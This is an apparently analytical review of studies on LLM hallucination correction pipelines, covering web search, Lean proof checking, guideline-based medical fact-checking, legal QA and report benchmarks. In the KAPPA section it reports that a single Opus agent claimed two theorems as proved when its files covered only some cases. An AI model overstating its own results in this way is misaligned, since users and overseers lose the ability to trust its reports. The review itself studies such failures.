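Correction helps when a draft has many errors and the verifier can find them, so a gain on one kind of text may disappear on another. Most of the gains so far were measured on the methods' own benchmarks, often biographies written by small or older models. Many newer models reason and search the web before they answer, which changes the number and kind of errors that remain.

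### What web search leaves to correct

*HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) uses 950 opening questions about legal cases, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. Each conversation lasts three turns, and another model writes the follow-up questions based on the earlier answers. Every prompt to the tested model includes an instruction to cite sources for factual claims.

In the first three domains, a judge extracts claims, downloads the cited pages and PDFs, and checks whether each source exists and contains what the model attributes to it. A claim fails if either check fails. Programming answers rarely cite anything, so the judge reads the whole answer and fails it if the code installs, imports or calls something that doesn't exist.

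The researchers tested each of two models with and without web search. The table shows the share of claims that failed or, for programming, the share of answers that failed.

| Model | Legal cases | Research papers | Medical guidelines | Programming | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 33.5% | 75.3% | 74.0% | 32.2% | 53.8% |
| The same, with search | 35.6% | 52.6% | 48.8% | 15.8% | 38.2% |
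| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.8% | 84.0% | 85.6% | 25.7% | 60.0% |
| The same, with search | 33.0% | 29.6% | 29.2% | 29.0% | 30.2% |

These figures count a true claim with the wrong source as a failure, so they are not rates of false statements. A model that has to cite from memory will often get the source wrong. The judge is also imperfect, agreeing with human annotators on 88% of decisions about content in a sample of about 120 claims. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models, so the absolute levels are probably out of date.

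The measured benefit of a correction pipeline depends heavily on the test questions. Fan and colleagues note that GPT-5 models had a hallucination rate of around 1% on LongFact without browsing. On their own benchmark, GPT-5 with reasoning and no search failed 64.8% of the time. The two benchmarks count errors differently, but a pipeline tested on LongFact with such a model would have almost nothing to fix.

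Search mainly fixes references. On research questions, it cut the share of claims with a wrong reference from 28.1% to 6.4% for GPT-5.2 and from 38.6% to 7.0% for Opus 4.5. Content failures, in which the source doesn't support the claim, fell from 73.8% to 51.6% for GPT-5.2 and from 83.9% to 29.5% for Opus 4.5. In one such failure, a model correctly cited the paper on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, but wrote that the questions cover time-sensitive knowledge. The paper's criteria require answers that don't change over time.

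Some of these failures happened because many papers are available mainly as PDFs, and the tested models couldn't open PDFs from the links they found. A verifier that reads the full paper would have evidence that the writing model lacked. This seems the best reason to add a claim checker to a model that already searches, though HALLUHARD tests only search.

More reasoning is not a reliable substitute for verification. On legal questions, GPT-5.2's failure rate was 46.4% without reasoning, 28.8% at the low setting, 33.5% at medium and 25.7% at high. Opus 4.5 stayed at about 45% at every setting. Answers with more reasoning tended to be longer and to cite more sources, which created more chances to fail.

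Errors also carry over from one turn to the next. Between 3% and 20% of the wrong references in a model's first answer reappeared in a later one, so a checker for a chat system should correct each answer before the next question. By contrast, programming tasks had fewer failures in later turns, apparently because users' requests became narrower.

### A newer model with and without a pipeline

*KAPPA* (She and Wang, 2026) compares a checking pipeline with direct use of a model from autumn 2026, but on mathematical proofs rather than ordinary factual claims. KAPPA treats each numbered result in a statistics paper as a separate unit. Agents running on Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 translate the result and its proof into Lean, a proof assistant that checks every step mechanically. A separate agent compares the translated statement with the printed one before any attempt to prove it.

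For comparison, She and Wang also ran Opus 5.5 on the same three papers as a single agent with the same Lean installation and as a chat with no tools. The papers contain 23 results in scope, and each paper already had a published correction from its authors.

| | KAPPA | Single agent with Lean | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results classified correctly | 23 | 20 | 21 |
| Verdicts with a hidden assumption, a narrowed statement or no Lean evidence | 0 | 6 | 13 |

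All three approaches found the published errors. The pipeline's clearest benefit was that it didn't overstate what it had proved. The single agent, for example, reported two theorems as proved when its files covered only some of the cases.

The difference in correct classifications is weaker evidence. It comes entirely from the longest paper, and the answer key included problems that KAPPA found and the researchers then confirmed by hand. A problem that all three approaches missed would not have counted against any of them. A first check with KAPPA cost $36 to $65 per paper.

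The cardiology experiment with GPT-5.4 suggests that a pipeline can still remove some, perhaps a third, of a recent model's errors on ordinary facts. But GPT-5.4 wrote those answers from memory, so the experiment doesn't show how much a claim checker helps when the model has already used search.

### Medical answers checked against guidelines

The oncology study that inspired the cardiology pipeline is a more favorable case. In *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking*, Vladika, Domres and colleagues (2026) started with answers that GPT-4o had written from retrieved guideline passages. The model then split each answer into atomic claims, a median of seven, and retrieved seven new passages for each claim. It labeled each claim true or false, rewrote false claims for up to three rounds, and then rewrote the answer.

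The verifier also received the user's question. Otherwise it would have rejected facts about the patient, such as age or previous treatment, because they aren't in any guideline.

The researchers used 215 questions in four sets. One set consisted of real cases from a tumor board, a meeting where specialists decide how to treat a cancer patient.

| Question set | Questions | Answers improved | Answers made worse | Detection recall | Verifier precision |
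|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prostate cancer, used for tuning | 50 | 20% | 8% | 78% | 66% |
| Prostate and breast cancer | 60 | 10% | 0% | 47% | 100% |
| Tumor board | 40 | 50% | 7.5% | 46% | 85% |
| Neurology | 65 | 7.7% | 3% | 52% | 86% |

Based on these percentages, correction improved about 41 answers and made 9 worse. It also improved more answers than it harmed on every set the researchers had not used for tuning.

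The tumor-board cases probably gained most because the pipeline had the most to correct in them. The verifier flagged something in 80% of those answers, compared with 12% in the other cancer test set. The other set's questions came from the guidelines themselves, so ordinary RAG already handled most of them.

The largest gain, on the tumor-board answers, has the weakest evaluation. One scientist, supervised by the physician who had written the pipeline's prompts, rated those answers. Four physicians rated the answers in the set with a 10% improvement, without knowing which version they were reading.

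The verifier missed about half of the wrong facts outside the tuning set. The abstract gives a hallucination detection rate of 80%, but the results table shows 0% to 50%, depending on the set. The 80% may refer to the 78% detection recall for all kinds of error on the tuning set.

Adding four worked examples to each prompt raised the share of false claims the verifier caught from 44% to 78%, but lowered its precision from 95% to 61%. Vladika and colleagues chose the version with examples because they expected the rewriting step to dismiss false alarms. Relying on that is risky, since the cardiology reviser turned 15 correct claims into errors.

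The team then tested 16 models on AMEGA, a benchmark with 135 questions about 20 patient cases and 1,337 scoring criteria. GPT-4o scored the answers. Checking improved the scores of all 16 models, including the reasoning model o1, which scored highest after checking. Llama 3.2 3B, the smallest model named in the results, improved the most.

Larger models tended to gain less, with a correlation of −0.75 between improvement and the logarithm of model size. The published p-value implies a sample of only about eight models, so the exact strength of the correlation is uncertain. But the trend fits the break-even rule, since a stronger model leaves fewer errors to correct. o1 also improved, which shows that reasoning alone had not removed every error the check could fix.

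### When a source exists but correction barely helps

Law looks like a promising field for claim checking because statutes settle many questions. Nguyen, El-Haj and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Cross-Lingual Legal QA for Vietnamese Labour Law* with 231 questions in Vietnamese and English. The small model Qwen3-8B wrote answers from retrieved articles of law, and GPT-4o-mini split the answers into claims.

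A program then checks that the article cited in each claim was among those retrieved and looks for missing obligations or exceptions. If the claim passes, GPT-4o-mini decides whether the article supports it. Qwen3-8B rewrites claims that have an invalid citation or contradict the article.

The test isolates the corrector's effect unusually well because the researchers scored the same answers immediately before and after correction, so differences in retrieval or writing could not affect the result. The table shows the scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, for the three versions of the system that answered in English. The versions differ in whether a model translated the question or the retrieved law.

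| | Question translated | Nothing translated | Law translated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citations, before → after | 0.414 → 0.435 | 0.412 → 0.446 | 0.409 → 0.437 |
| Exceptions | 0.593 → 0.593 | 0.643 → 0.648 | 0.684 → 0.688 |
| Procedures | 0.278 → 0.270 | 0.329 → 0.338 | 0.348 → 0.359 |
| Support from the cited article | 0.886 → 0.877 | 0.909 → 0.908 | 0.908 → 0.902 |

Only the citation scores improved reliably. One useful correction fixed an answer that had based the 85% minimum wage on the employee's old job instead of the job performed during probation. But 14% to 46% of the answers the corrector changed got a worse overall score, depending on the version of the system.

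The system's design partly explains this. It deliberately didn't rewrite claims with missing exceptions, because doing so without a clear supporting passage could introduce a different error. It also couldn't restore a filing deadline or required step that the answer never mentioned, because there was no claim to check.

Retrieval was a bigger obstacle, because for about a third of the English questions, none of the five retrieved articles was listed in the reference answer. If a corrector faithfully follows the wrong article, its answer will match that article but address the wrong law.

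The automatic support scores may not reflect legal quality. Two graduate students with legal training rated answers to 27 of the questions, and answers with higher scores tended to get worse ratings for factual grounding. Nguyen and colleagues therefore treat the scores as diagnostics. The study is good evidence that this corrector changed little, but we can't tell from it whether the changes made the answers legally better.

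The article itself is an even more convenient source for checking a news summary. In *Cross-platform epistemic verification for improving factual reliability in AI-generated news summarization*, Xie and Ni (2026) tested their system on 100 summaries, 43 faithful and 57 with a small planted error. The system gathers evidence from Wikipedia, a web search and the first 2,000 characters of the article. GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-Chat each rate how strongly the evidence contradicts a claim, from 0 to 1, and the system rewrites the claim if their average rating exceeds 0.5.

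Correction raised the factuality score from 81 to 82 out of 100. The score for faithful summaries stayed at 99, and the score for falsified ones rose from 67 to 69. The system did no measurable damage only because it changed almost nothing. When Llama 3.3 70B extracted and rewrote the claims, the system made no edits, although more than half of the summaries were wrong.

The default version also fixed little by another measure. An NLI model estimated the probability that each falsified summary agreed with the correct one, and the default version raised the average from 21% to 25%. Fully correcting two or three of the 57 summaries would raise it by the same amount.

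Having the right source in the prompt did not ensure that the verifiers used it. The rule for combining the two ratings may be too cautious. If one model rates the contradiction at 0.9 and the other at 0, the average is 0.45 and the error stays. Cutting the article at 2,000 characters could also remove the sentence that exposes an error.

Xie and Ni also report that three human raters gave corrected summaries 4.08 out of 5 for factual reliability, compared with 3.72 for the originals. This increase is hard to reconcile with so few edits. Even if three corrected summaries in the sample of 50 had gone from the lowest rating to the highest, the average would have risen by only 0.24. The raters may have scored many identical texts differently, so this result is weak evidence of a benefit.

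### Long reports and the limits of checking facts

A research report can have accurate facts and still answer the question badly. *DEER* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) scores these qualities separately. It contains 50 report assignments, written with the help of experts in 13 fields, and rates each report from 1 to 10 on seven dimensions. "Information integrity" measures whether sources support the report's claims. "Request fulfillment" measures whether the report does what the user asked, and "analytical soundness" measures whether it is well reasoned.

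The table compares three reasoning models without and with web search.

| Model | Information integrity | Request fulfillment | Analytical soundness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 2.11 → 5.57 | 5.54 → 5.50 | 6.21 → 6.05 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.27 → 6.92 | 5.08 → 4.57 | 5.70 → 5.14 |
| Qwen3-235B | 1.14 → 5.10 | 5.03 → 4.22 | 5.32 → 4.44 |

Search greatly improved information integrity, partly because the checker uses the web pages that a report cites, and a model without search has trouble citing any. But request fulfillment and analytical soundness slipped for all three models. Han and colleagues suggest that a large amount of outside information can make the problem and the argument less clear.

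DEER tests search rather than correction, but a claim checker would probably have the same limitation. It can verify a figure in a report on solar power, but it has no claim to check when the report leaves out a comparison with other technologies. The plans in the Trane test failed in a similar way, because a list of facts had omitted requirements that applied to the whole project.

Even the factual part of a report is hard to extract. DEER's chosen extractor found 91% of the claims that experts had marked, but its F1 score for separating claims that need checking from those that don't was only 79%. In one of the researchers' examples, a report cites a source for the efficiency of a new solar cell and later says, without a source, that the panels can withstand a Category 4 hurricane. The module can apply an earlier citation to a later sentence that depends on it, but it doesn't verify the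 hurricane claim because none of the report's sources cover it. A correction pipeline should search for evidence on such claims instead of skipping them.

*CryptoAnalystBench* (Eswaran, Golev and colleagues, 2026) found a similar divide in answers to 198 questions from users of a cryptocurrency assistant. The answers came from five models that could search the web and query market databases. A checker looked for each claim in the material the models had retrieved and classified 1.2% to 5.5% of claims as fabricated, meaning that nothing in that material supported them.

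Other problems seemed more common. Depending on the model, 10% to 17% of answers left out an important risk or mechanism, and 10% to 16% answered only part of the question or misread it. Between 5% and 17% used old data or didn't say which period the data covered.

These percentages aren't directly comparable, because the first is a share of claims and the others are shares of answers. If 1.5% of claims are fabricated and each answer has 50 independent claims, about 53% of answers contain at least one fabrication. Fabrication could therefore affect more answers than any other problem on the list.

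The benchmark shows how an answer can be wrong even when every claim has a source. In one case, two tools gave different all-time highs for the same token, $0.195 and $0.1812, and the model reported one without mentioning the conflict. A verifier that accepts support from any retrieved document would pass either figure, but comparing the sources would reveal that they disagree.

Eswaran and colleagues tried to reduce these failures by specifying the relevant dates in prompts and instructing models to favor database results over web pages and give more depth when needed. The prompts improved depth and relevance for the stronger models but made some weaker models worse. This kind of prompting is an alternative to checking claims, but it apparently needs a capable model.

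Checking looks more useful when a report describes records that the pipeline already has. In KAPPA, an agent on Sonnet 5.5 summarizes the results for the paper's authors, and a separate agent on Opus 5.5 compares every statement with the run's own files. The second agent found between 9 and 25 problems in each of 14 draft reports. Of the 224 problems, She and Wang classed 14 as major, 77 as moderate and 133 as minor.

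The major problems were mostly statements that the records did not support. One draft advised the authors to add an argument for a "well known" fact, although no reviewing agent had suggested this. Another kind of error was crediting evidence to the wrong agent. Minor problems included wrong line numbers, which are tedious for a person to check but easy for an agent with access to the files.

These counts don't measure how many problems the fact-checker missed or raised by mistake. But finding a major problem in 12 of 14 drafts is a strong reason to check reports by newer models, at least when the records are complete and the check is small compared with the work the report describes.

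### The conditions that matter

The table lists the conditions that seem to affect whether a pipeline helps. "Measured" means a study recorded the result, and "inferred" marks a conclusion drawn from related results.

| Condition | Where gains are larger | Where gains are smaller |
|---|---|---|
| An authoritative source exists | Measured: guideline checks improved about 41 of Vladika and colleagues' 215 answers and harmed 9. | Inferred: a price forecast or a piece of advice may have no source that settles it. |
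| The facts are rare | Measured, for search only: Opus 4.5's failures on research papers fell from 84.0% to 29.6%. | Inferred: LongFact topics leave a strong model with few errors to correct. |
| The model is strong | Measured: the small Llama 3.2 3B gained the most on AMEGA. | Measured: in the chemistry study, only 1% of GPT-5.5's formulas were wrong before correction. |
| Claims are easy to extract | Inferred: names, dates and quantities need little context. | Measured: correction brought no reliable gain on exceptions or procedures in labor law. |
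| The answer depends on synthesis | Measured: Chain-of-Verification removed about half of the unsupported facts in biographies. | Measured, for search only: analytical soundness did not improve in Han and colleagues' reports. |

Only the row on model strength comes from tests that gave different models the same questions. The other rows compare tasks that differ in several ways. The labor-law study, for example, combined a small model, weak retrieval and claims with many conditions, so it can't show which of these limited the gain most.

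Obscure facts give the checker more errors to find, but they are also harder to retrieve, and the model may not signal that it needs help. When Fan and colleagues tested models with 350 short questions, the models often declined to answer about invented artworks or research papers but tended to guess about real ones that were obscure. They seemed to have enough information to identify the item as possibly real, but not enough to describe it correctly. Retrieval that starts only when the model shows uncertainty could miss some of these guesses.

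Most of the evidence in three of these rows (rare facts, easy extraction and low dependence on synthesis) comes from biographies and other encyclopedic topics. Several methods for confidence filtering and retrieval during writing were also tested mainly on these topics. Biographies suit these methods because they consist mostly of names, dates and events, which a single web page can often confirm, and because removing one doubtful sentence rarely ruins the rest.

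Large gains on biographies may not carry over to other tasks. In Luo and colleagues' experiments, for example, retrieval had a large advantage over selective answering on biographies but not on general questions.

A company's internal records share some of the advantages of biographies, since a price list or staff register can settle many claims. They should also contain plenty of facts missing from a model's training data, so drafts written from memory would have many errors to correct. Of these tests, KAPPA's fact check comes closest to this situation, but its records came from a single run and were already organized for checking. A company with duplicate entries and outdated files would have to find the right record before checking a claim.
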